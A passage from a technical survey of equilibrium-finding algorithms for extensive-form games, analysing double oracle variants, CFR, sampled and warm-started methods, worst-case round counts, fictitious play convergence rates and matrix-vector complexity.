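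That reassurance doesn't hold in real runs, which need far fewer iterations than the bounds. A pair of best responses traverses the same tree as one iteration of CFR on the full game, in which each player updates in turn. If CFR reaches the target accuracy in 1,000 iterations, a double oracle run that computes more than about 1,000 pairs can't beat CFR, however small its restricted games are, unless its walks skip much of the tree. In practice, the total number of best-response computations therefore has to stay well below the number of CFR iterations the full game would take.

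The condition kX³ < |S|³ is also stricter than necessary, because it uses the size of the last restricted game for all k of them. The proof keeps their separate sizes until its final step. If the restricted game grows in equal steps, the sum of the cubes is X³(k + 1)²/(4k), about a quarter of kX³ when k is large.

| Windows | Largest X/\|S\|, all games as large as the last | Largest X/\|S\|, growth in equal steps |
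|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | 22% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 16% |

For Leduc poker with duplicated actions, we can take the last restricted game as 43% of the full game and the number of windows as 17, both from experiments with XDO. Then kX³ is 1.35 times |S|³, so the published condition favours CFR. But if the restricted game grows in equal steps, the sum is 0.38 times |S|³, which favours double oracle. PDO did clearly beat CFR+ in experiments on this game.

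The cube comes from the standard CFR bound, in which the number of iterations grows with the square of the number of information sets. With a regret minimiser whose iterations grow only linearly, the condition would be stricter, kX² < |S|². With 16 windows, the last restricted game would then have to stay below 25% of the full game instead of 40%.

### AdaDO in practice

For an accuracy of 0.001 in Leduc poker, AdaDO's formula gives an interval of 1.6 million iterations between best responses once the restricted game is close to the full game. PDO did best with periods of 50 and 100. Tang and colleagues say the theoretical schedule may perform poorly because real runs need much less computation than the bound implies, so their practical version multiplies the interval by a factor α between 0 and 1. To bring 1.6 million down to 100, α would have to be about 1/16,000. The program also checks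 exploitability regularly and computes best responses early if exploitability is no longer falling quickly.

AdaDO is meant to remove the need to tune PDO's period for every game. The practical version has three settings of its own: α, how often to check exploitability, and how small an improvement counts as too slow. It keeps only the theory's rule that the interval grows in proportion to the size of the restricted game, so one value of α may suit games of different sizes better than one fixed period would.

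Tang and colleagues compared AdaDO with Linear CFR and with PDO at a period of 100. Exploitability fell fastest with AdaDO in Sequential Blotto, Leduc poker, its duplicated version and Large Kuhn Poker. In the other games, AdaDO ended at about the same exploitability as PDO. The node counts include best responses but not exploitability measurements. Leaving those out is reasonable when they only serve to draw the graphs, but if the count also omits the checks used to decide when AdaDO stops early, it understates the number of nodes AdaDO visits.

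The smallest share of the available actions that PDO played at any information set was 33% in Leduc poker and 25% in Oshi-Zumo, as the previous section reported, and 50% in Kuhn poker and Large Kuhn Poker. These minimums are weaker evidence than they appear that double oracle benefits from small supports. A single action is 50% of two actions, 33% of three and 25% of four, so the minimums only show that somewhere in the game the strategy doesn't randomise, which is also true of a player who always calls with the king in Kuhn poker. In Large Kuhn Poker, a minimum of 50% means that PDO kept at least half of the actions even where players can choose among many bet sizes. Tang and colleagues concede that the average share is close to 100% in some games, but point out that dropping a single action can still remove a large part of the tree, since the program no longer visits anything that follows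 it.

### Sampling the restricted game

To reduce the X³ in the leading term, Tang and colleagues also tried solving the restricted games with outcome-sampling Monte Carlo CFR, which follows a single line of play in each iteration. An iteration then visits about H nodes, where H is the depth of the game, instead of |Sⱼ|. The program still computes exact best responses. Balancing surplus iterations against best responses now gives

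m(j) = √(|Aⱼ||Sⱼ|³/H) / ε

and a total of k|A|HX²/ε² + 2k√(|A|H)·X^1.5/ε nodes. Stochastic Adaptive Double Oracle (SADO) uses this interval, and Stochastic Periodic Double Oracle (SPDO) uses a fixed one. On paper, sampling reduces the leading term by a factor of X/H.

This proof also counts a best response as |Sⱼ| nodes, and here the error matters more because the iterations take less work. Suppose H = 10 in the example with a million information sets. The sampled iterations visit 30 million nodes per window, but SADO's interval of 5,477 iterations results in about 550 best responses, which visit 550 million nodes. Using the full node count of a best response, the best interval is about 548,000 iterations and the total is 42 million nodes.

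The saving also depends on leaving out outcome sampling's factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any final history that matters. Tang and colleagues include the factor when they introduce the method, following Lanctot and colleagues, but omit it from their theorems. The factor grows with the size of the game. If each of the 100 information sets in the example allows at least two actions, the tree has at least 101 final histories. If chance and the opponent can reach all of them, δ is below 1/100 and the bound on iterations grows by a factor of more than 10,000. Each iteration visits a tenth as many nodes, so the bound on total nodes visited is over a thousand times larger than without sampling.

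A better analysis reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) bounds the regret of any sampled method by its regret on the estimated payoffs plus a term for estimation error. The error term depends much less on the required confidence than in the older bound. At 99.9% confidence, a factor of 45 falls to 3.7. But both parts of the bound grow with the range of the estimated payoffs, which depends on how rarely the program samples some sequences. The paper describes a balanced sampling strategy that gives each of a player's nonempty sequences a weight of at least one divided by the number of such sequences. A player with 50 information sets and three actions at each has 150 nonempty sequences, so an estimate can still be 150 times as large as the true payoff.

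External sampling would avoid the factor. Tang and colleagues preferred outcome sampling because it can learn from actual play. That ability is of little use in their experiments, since computing exact best responses already requires having the whole game in memory.

They also give a bound for learned best responses, which counts each one as H nodes, the length of a single play. One play can't be enough to learn a best response, because it tries only one action at each information set it reaches. In the example's full game, a player with 500,000 information sets and three actions at each would need on the order of 600 million episodes in the worst case to learn a best response accurate to within 0.05, by Bai and colleagues' lower bound. At ten nodes per episode, that is 6 billion nodes, compared with ten in the theorem and about a million for an exact computation. The error doesn't affect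 the experiments, which all use exact best responses.

### What the sampled runs showed

The table gives the number of nodes, in millions, that each method visited to reach a given exploitability. The figures in brackets are the spreads that Tang and colleagues report.

| Game and exploitability | SADO | SPDO | Monte Carlo CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Kuhn Poker, 0.5 | 0.65 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.02) | 0.69 (0.62) |
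| Large Kuhn Poker, 0.005 | 1.68 (0.65) | 3.62 (1.61) | 43.05 (44.88) |
| Kuhn poker, 0.2 | 0.003 (0.001) | 0.02 (0.0) | 0.043 (0.0) |
| Kuhn poker, 0.0003 | 34.59 (13.23) | 95.48 (35.99) | 87.79 (75.33) |

In Large Kuhn Poker, all three methods did about equally well at low accuracy. To reach 0.005, Monte Carlo CFR visited 26 times as many nodes as SADO on average. The spread across Monte Carlo CFR's runs was larger than their average of 43 million nodes, so a few unlucky runs may account for much of the gap.

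In ordinary Kuhn poker, Monte Carlo CFR needed 87.79 million nodes to reach the higher accuracy and SPDO needed 95.48 million. This 8% difference is small compared with the spreads, so the two methods are better described as equal. SADO needed 34.59 million, 39% as many as Monte Carlo CFR, but that gap is also smaller than Monte Carlo CFR's spread. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the double oracle methods as needing significantly fewer nodes. Kuhn poker is also an odd test of sampling, because its tree has only 58 nodes and SADO's total is equivalent to about 600,000 full passes.

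The 1/δ² factor missing from the theorems may explain why double oracle helps in the larger game. If the restricted game allows half of the actions at each of two successive decisions, uniform sampling reaches each remaining line of play four times as often. The estimates are less noisy, and 1/δ² falls by a factor of 16. This advantage doesn't depend on the reduced computation per iteration, which is the theorem's main point.

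Sequential Blotto shows a similar pattern. Monte Carlo CFR improved quickly at first and then stalled at a low accuracy, while SPDO and SADO kept improving, though SADO did no better than SPDO. SPDO's results differed clearly between periods of 1,000 and 5,000, which supports letting the program set the period itself.

### Keeping what earlier windows learned

The factor k appears in all these bounds because the program starts each restricted game from scratch. Tang and colleagues therefore tried warm starting. When the restricted game grows, the program keeps the regret totals and accumulated strategy for the old actions and gives each new action a small fixed starting value.

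The paper does not prove that this reduces the number of iterations, and says a proof would be hard to find because the sets of actions and information sets keep changing. The old regrets also come from an earlier restricted game. The opponent may have gained actions since then, which can turn a good action into a bad one.

The new action also starts at a disadvantage, although the program added it because it was a best response. If an old action has a regret total of 40 and the new one starts at 0.01, regret matching plays the new action once in 4,000 times. If the new action earns 0.5 more per iteration, it takes about 80 iterations to reach a probability of one half, which it would have had immediately after a cold start. If the old totals are in the thousands, the delay is thousands of iterations.

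In experiments, warm starting reduced exploitability considerably in Sequential Blotto, Large Kuhn Poker and a version of Leduc poker with ten cards, but made little difference in the other games. The largest gain was in Large Kuhn Poker, where exploitability fell by a factor of more than 100 million. Tang and colleagues describe this as the advantage over double oracle without warm starting in their introduction, but as the advantage over Linear CFR in their results section. Saving k cold starts can't explain a factor this large, because CFR would need 100 million times as many iterations to match it even if error fell in proportion to 1/T. Something specific to this game is probably responsible, so the result is weak evidence about other games.

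*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives a way to start new strategies that does have a bound. It treats the game as a matrix of complete strategies and uses multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential of its latest payoff. Because payoffs are linear, a strategy's total payoff over the past τ rounds equals τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so the program can compute with one evaluation the weight a new strategy would have had if it had been available from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have had 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, respectively. A cold start would give each of them 1/3.

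The number of rounds in the bound is then proportional to a sum with one term for each added strategy. That term is −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of play that the new strategy takes on arrival. In the example q is 1/2, so the term is ln 2, or about 0.69. A cold start with K strategies adds ln K. If a player goes from one strategy to 100, one at a time, the sum is 364 with cold starts and about 69 if each new strategy takes half of the play, so the bound falls by a factor of about five. It still grows in proportion to k, because each new strategy adds a term. In general, Wang and colleagues improve the bound from k ln k/ε² rounds to k/ε², but only if the sum grows no faster than k. The bound also covers only deviations to strategies the program has already found.

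The condition can fail because the reconstructed weights become extreme in long runs. With the learning rate of 1/11 that Wang and colleagues used, a new strategy that would have earned 0.1 more per round than an old one over 1,000 rounds gets almost 9,000 times the old one's weight, so the player uses it nearly all the time. They therefore tested a discounted version, which divides the exponent by a constant β. With β = 10, the new strategy gets only 2.5 times the old one's weight.

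In Kuhn poker, the method needed about 20 best responses with reconstructed weights to build a set of strategies containing a near-exact equilibrium, compared with about 55 with cold starts. In Leduc poker, the undiscounted version had the lowest exploitability of the methods based on multiplicative weights. But when the researchers made the best responses inaccurate, it did worse than cold starts in Leduc poker and in a four-card version of Goofspiel, and a discount of 50 worked better. They chose the best discount for each game after seeing the results. Their graphs count best responses, so they don't show how many nodes the methods visited.

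Wang and colleagues set the interval between best responses separately, at 50 times the natural logarithm of the number of strategies, rounded down. The interval is 34 rounds with two strategies and 243 rounds with 130. It grows much more slowly than AdaDO's interval, which is proportional to the size of the restricted game.

Their reconstruction doesn't carry over directly to CFR on a game tree. The regret for an action depends on what the player would have done after taking it, and a player who never had the action has no record of that. Regret-based pruning replaces a similar missing record with a single best response, but only for actions with negative regret totals, which the player wouldn't have used. If an action that double oracle has just added had been available earlier, it would often have had a positive total, and the player would already have been using it under regret matching.

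## From 2024: how many best responses the worst case demands

Double oracle takes more computation as k, the number of restricted games, grows. For plain double oracle and PSRO, which add complete strategies, the only general limit on k so far was the number of pure strategies. In 2024, Zhang and Sandholm built small games in which plain double oracle needs exponentially many rounds.

### One new number per round

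Two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1 at the same time. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. In the only equilibrium, both players name n − 1, because every other number loses to it.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while every higher number wins only 1. Both players add 1 and now name it in the restricted game, so the best response becomes 2. Each round adds one number. Stopping early doesn't help, because until n − 1 enters the restricted game, either player could still gain 2 points by deviating. If the players start with random numbers, the higher one is about 2n/3 on average, which leaves about n/3 rounds.

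The game has a short description even when n is huge. Let n = 2ᵈ, and let the players submit their numbers in binary, one hidden bit at a time, starting from the left. If the difference between the numbers so far is D, the players' next bits, b₁ and b₂, change it to 2D + b₁ − b₂. Once the difference reaches 2 or more in either direction, it never shrinks below 2. The game therefore only needs to track whether the difference is 0, 1, −1, at least 2 or at most −2, which takes at most five states per bit. With d = 20, about 100 states describe a game with 1,048,576 numbers, and double oracle needs about 350,000 rounds on average from a random start.

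A better mix of the stored strategies would not help. If m is the highest number in the opponent's mix, m + 1 wins 2 points against m and 1 against everything lower, while any higher number wins 1 against every number in the mix. The best response is therefore never above m + 1, so fictitious play and all variants of PSRO that respond to mixes of stored strategies move up at most one number per round. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tailor each worst-case matrix to one rule for choosing the mix. Knowing the full matrix would make those games faster to solve, but not the number game.

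The number game has few states but many information sets. A player who remembers their own bits has 2ᵈ − 1 information sets, or 1,048,575 for d = 20. The number of rounds therefore grows only linearly in the number of information sets. Games described by a few hidden states are also hard for any method. Solving them is PSPACE-complete even with a single player, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

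### Exponentially many rounds on a small tree

In Zhang and Sandholm's other main example, the worst-case number of best responses is also exponential in the number of information sets. Chance picks one of d tables with equal probability, both players see which one, and each chooses 0 or 1 at the same time. The winner gets 1 point from the loser. At the first table, player 1 wins if the choices match. At every other table, player 1 loses only by choosing 0 when player 2 chooses 1, so player 1 should always choose 1. In one equilibrium, both players toss a coin at the first table and choose 1 everywhere else, so each mixes only two pure strategies.

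Each pure strategy is a string of d bits, one for each table. The table shows a run with d = 3 in which player 1 starts with 111, player 2 starts with 000, and every tie is broken unfavorably.

| Round | Solution of the restricted game (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111, 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 111, 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 111, 010 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 111, 011 | 011 | nothing |

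Against 111, player 2 can win only at the first table, so all four strategies that start with 0 are equally good responses. Player 1 can win at every table by copying player 2's strategy, but player 2 moves on to the next string before the copy enters the restricted game. None of player 1's earlier copies does better than 111 against the new string, because each loses at one or more of the later tables. Player 1 therefore still plays 111 in the solution of the restricted game.

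With d tables, double oracle takes at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ rounds, and player 1 could gain 2/d in each of them. With 30 tables, the tree has 211 nodes and 60 information sets, and a linear program for it is very small, but double oracle needs at least 536,870,912 rounds to get exploitability below 0.067.

If ties between best responses break favorably, the run ends in round 3 for any d. Player 1's first response could equally be 0 at the first table and 1 everywhere else. That strategy beats everything that starts with 0, so player 2 has to respond with a 1 at the first table, and both players then have the strategies they need. The bad responses are plausible, since a program that tries low numbers first and prefers responses it hasn't stored yet would choose exactly those in the table. But the worst case also requires the solver to return the unhelpful equilibrium of the restricted game every time.

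Zhang and Sandholm give five constructions, each with a different requirement. All of them take exponentially many rounds in d.

| Game | Form | Equilibrium support | What must go badly | Accuracy that stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of d bits | states | exponential | nothing | only exponentially fine |
| Higher number wins, 2 points for winning by one | states, hidden bits | 1 | nothing, from a random start | constant |
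| Higher number wins 1 point | states | 1 | best responses | constant |
| A similar number game that is not zero-sum | tree | 1 | start and restricted equilibria | order of 1/d |
| Tables with 0 or 1 | tree | 2 | start, restricted equilibria and best responses | 2/d |

The last example no longer works if double oracle adds a response only when it gains at least some α > 0. Player 2 then never adds 001, 010 or 011 in the run above, because they gain nothing. The threshold doesn't affect the game with 2-point wins, where every response gains 2 points. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a threshold like this guarantees a polynomial number of rounds on zero-sum trees, and whether there is an exponential example on a tree that relies less on ties.

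Methods that add actions don't have this problem on a tree. With 30 tables, the players have 60 information sets with two actions each, so XDO needs at most 61 rounds by the earlier count, however ties are broken. Once both actions are available at every table, the restricted game contains all 2³⁰ strategies of each player, while plain double oracle adds them one at a time. The same count gives no useful guarantee for the number game, whose tree has about two million information sets when d = 20.

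These worst-case examples are not typical. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to write out in full.

### Fictitious play and Karlin's conjecture

Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past play, does not use restricted games. Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Her proof implies that the error falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m + n − 2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the players' numbers of actions. With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so making the error ten times smaller could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always falls as t^(−1/2), in which case 100 times as many rounds would be enough.

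Fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in rock-paper-scissors. If both players always break ties in the same order, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is longer than the last because, as the history grows, it takes more rounds to shift the average enough to change the best response. At the end of every third run, exploitability is 4/(3√t), or about 0.044 after 900 rounds.

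Daskalakis and Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, both players choose one of n actions, and player 1 wins a point if the choices match. Many actions tie as best responses, and if an adversary breaks the ties in each round to slow convergence, the error falls only as t^(−1/n). If the players instead break ties by a fixed order of preference, the error falls at Karlin's rate, so the conjecture could still have been true without an adversary.

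*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player in which the error of fictitious play falls as t^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so the slow rate does not depend on how ties are broken. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds, then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so each visit begins as if that copy had just started. Each visit adds about t^(1/3) to the highest total payoff. There are about t^(1/3) visits in t rounds, so the total grows as t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives the rate. Both players use the tenth action only in the first round, to set the starting totals.

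*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) extended this to every exponent 1/k. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly builds a larger game around the previous one. Fictitious play follows the old game for a long stretch, then plays the added actions, which restore the conditions for another stretch. The game with exponent 1/k has (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, and after the first round every best response is unique. The exponent is 1/4 with 20 actions and 1/8 with 76. In the 76-action game, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

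Fictitious play therefore has no polynomial rate that holds for all games. Two questions remain open: how slow it can be with n actions when ties don't matter, and which games have Karlin's rate. On the first, the new games have an exponent of about 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows one as small as about 1/(2n).

A matrix game is a tree with one information set per player, so the matrix games on which fictitious play converges slowly are also slow examples for trees. Fictitious play therefore has a worse guarantee than CFR, which does about the same work per round and has error of order t^(−1/2) in every game.

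### Adding noise before responding

Fictitious play gains a regret guarantee if the learner adds a random number to each strategy's total payoff before choosing the strategy with the highest sum. This method, called follow-the-perturbed-leader, still takes one best response per round. With N strategies, its expected regret after T rounds is on the order of √(T ln N), as *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) restates from work by Kalai and Vempala.

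The noise solves the problem from the section on CFR, where two actions gave a payoff in alternate rounds and the one with the higher total always gave nothing in the next round. The totals differ by only half a point, while the added noise averages about 1,200 for a million rounds and two actions. The learner therefore picks each action with probability close to one half, and it earns almost as much as it would by playing either action every round.

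For a player with |Sᵢ| information sets, ln N is at most |Sᵢ| ln |A|, so the number of rounds grows with |Sᵢ| ln |A|/ε², not with N. A Leduc poker player has 468 information sets, so ln N is at most 514. At ε = 0.01, that gives about 5 million rounds, ignoring constants, compared with 26 billion iterations in the standard CFR bound.

This version can't run on Leduc poker, because it needs a separate random number for each of more than 10¹⁴⁰ strategies. A practical version adds noise to the sequences instead, and an ordinary best-response walk finds the strategy with the highest noisy total. Its bound is different but still grows polynomially with the number of sequences. Two learners who face each other should draw new noise in each round, because an adaptive opponent could exploit noise that stays fixed.

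The shortcut depends on the structure of the tree. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider an unstructured matrix game with N strategies per player. The program can look up any single payoff or obtain an exact best response to any mixed strategy, each in constant time. They prove that approximating the value of the game still takes on the order of √N time, and they give an algorithm that reaches an ε-equilibrium in about √N/ε² time. Without best responses, the time would be proportional to N. With 10¹⁴⁰ strategies, √N is 10⁷⁰, so best responses alone are of little help in an unstructured game of that size.

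Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoids this limit on a tree because a strategy's payoff is a sum over its sequences, so information about one sequence applies to every strategy that contains it. In the unstructured game, the learner can't infer anything from one strategy's payoff about the others.

### Fewer passes over the payoffs

Many solvers use the tree only to calculate what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. In a matrix game, this takes one matrix-vector product per player, the payoff matrix times the opponent's strategy. With the sequence matrix of a tree, it takes one pass over the final histories. A best-response walk uses the same payoffs and also picks the best action at each information set. The number of matrix-vector products is therefore a rough count of passes over the tree.

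For twenty years, the best methods needed on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) reduced this to ε^(−8/9), and *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) reduced it to ε^(−2/3). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Products | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
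|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | ε^(−2) | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| Nemirovski (2004), Nesterov (2005) | ε^(−1) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | ε^(−8/9) | 464 | 215,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | ε^(−2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |

No deterministic algorithm can do better than the last row, up to logarithms. The proof builds on a technique that Kornowski and Shamir (2024) used in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* to prove a weaker limit. The technique constructs the matrix while the algorithm runs, so that each answer reveals as little as possible but all the answers are consistent with one fixed matrix. If the algorithm stops after too few products, the game has a clearly positive value, but the algorithm's strategy doesn't secure a positive payoff.

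Two players who learn only from past play can't get their average regret below the order of 1/T after T rounds, so they need on the order of 1/ε rounds to reach an error of ε. The new algorithms need fewer because they can request the payoffs against any strategy, including ones that neither player would choose. Any matrix-vector product that barely improves the solution must reveal something new about the matrix, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

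The result is promising for game trees but doesn't provide a method for solving them. The theorems cover players who choose a probability distribution over a list of actions, not sequence weights on a tree. Treating each pure strategy as an action would fit the theorems, but each product would then involve an exponentially large matrix. Karmarkar and colleagues also note that using fewer products doesn't immediately shorten the running time, because the algorithm does other work between them. At ε = 0.001, the 2025 improvement is only a factor of about two, which the omitted logarithmic factors could cancel.

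### The hidden game problem

The exponential examples suggest that double oracle needs assumptions about the game to guarantee few rounds. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that a player has N strategies, including an unknown set of r good ones. Whatever the opponent does, each strategy in the set gives a payoff of at least 1, and every other strategy gives at most ρ < 1. Their example is a debate between AI systems, in which only a tiny fraction of all possible texts are relevant and grammatical arguments.

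Under this assumption, every best response belongs to the hidden set, so a learner that starts with one strategy and adds only best responses adds at most r strategies, however large N is. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to limit swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of each strategy with another. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum, while ordinary regret is enough in two-player zero-sum games. Their bound over T rounds is on the order of √(Tr³ log r), so the average swap regret falls to ε after about r³ log r/ε² rounds, or 230,000 for r = 10 and ε = 0.1.

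The proof has a gap, because the algorithm looks for new strategies only in the first log T rounds. Suppose the hidden set contains two strategies, one better against the opponent's action x and the other against y. In a run of a million rounds, the search ends after about 14. If the opponent plays x until then and y afterwards, the simpler of the two published algorithms never adds the second strategy and can lose up to ρ in almost every round. The full algorithm also runs follow-the-perturbed-leader over all N strategies, which keeps ordinary regret low, but the proof of its swap-regret bound uses the same step. Searching throughout the run would close the gap but require up to r best responses in every round.

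The assumption is also much stronger than assuming a small support. The number game has an equilibrium with one strategy per player, but its only hidden set is the whole game. Each number above 0 is the unique best response to the number below it, so the set must include it. The set must also include 0, because against n − 1, naming 0 loses 1 point and naming n − 2 loses 2. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be restrictive outside settings such as debate. They count rounds and calls to a best-response routine, treating each call as a single step, and they report no experiments.

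### Virtual Double Oracle

Virtual Double Oracle, Wang and colleagues' method from the previous section, doesn't need this assumption about the game. But its bound on rounds grows with the number of strategies added, which can be exponential. In the number game, the method computes best responses to the opponent's average play, so it also moves up at most one number at a time.

The bound also covers only what a player could gain from strategies already found. A program can measure the further gain from the rest of the game by computing an exact best response at the end, but no formula bounds that gain in advance.

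The experiments use two measures that roughly correspond to these two gains: the exploitability of the average play, and the exploitability of the equilibrium of the final restricted game, which indicates how good the discovered strategies are. The two measures can favour different settings. In four-card Goofspiel, the version that discounts reconstructed history by a factor of 50 had the least exploitable average play, while the undiscounted version found the better set of strategies.

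The graphs count best responses, which is a fair unit when each one takes a long training run but is less informative in small games. In the longest experiment, each player computed 3,000 best responses in a matrix game with 50 strategies per player. At most 49 of each player's responses could add a new strategy, so almost the whole run measures how well the method mixes strategies it already has.
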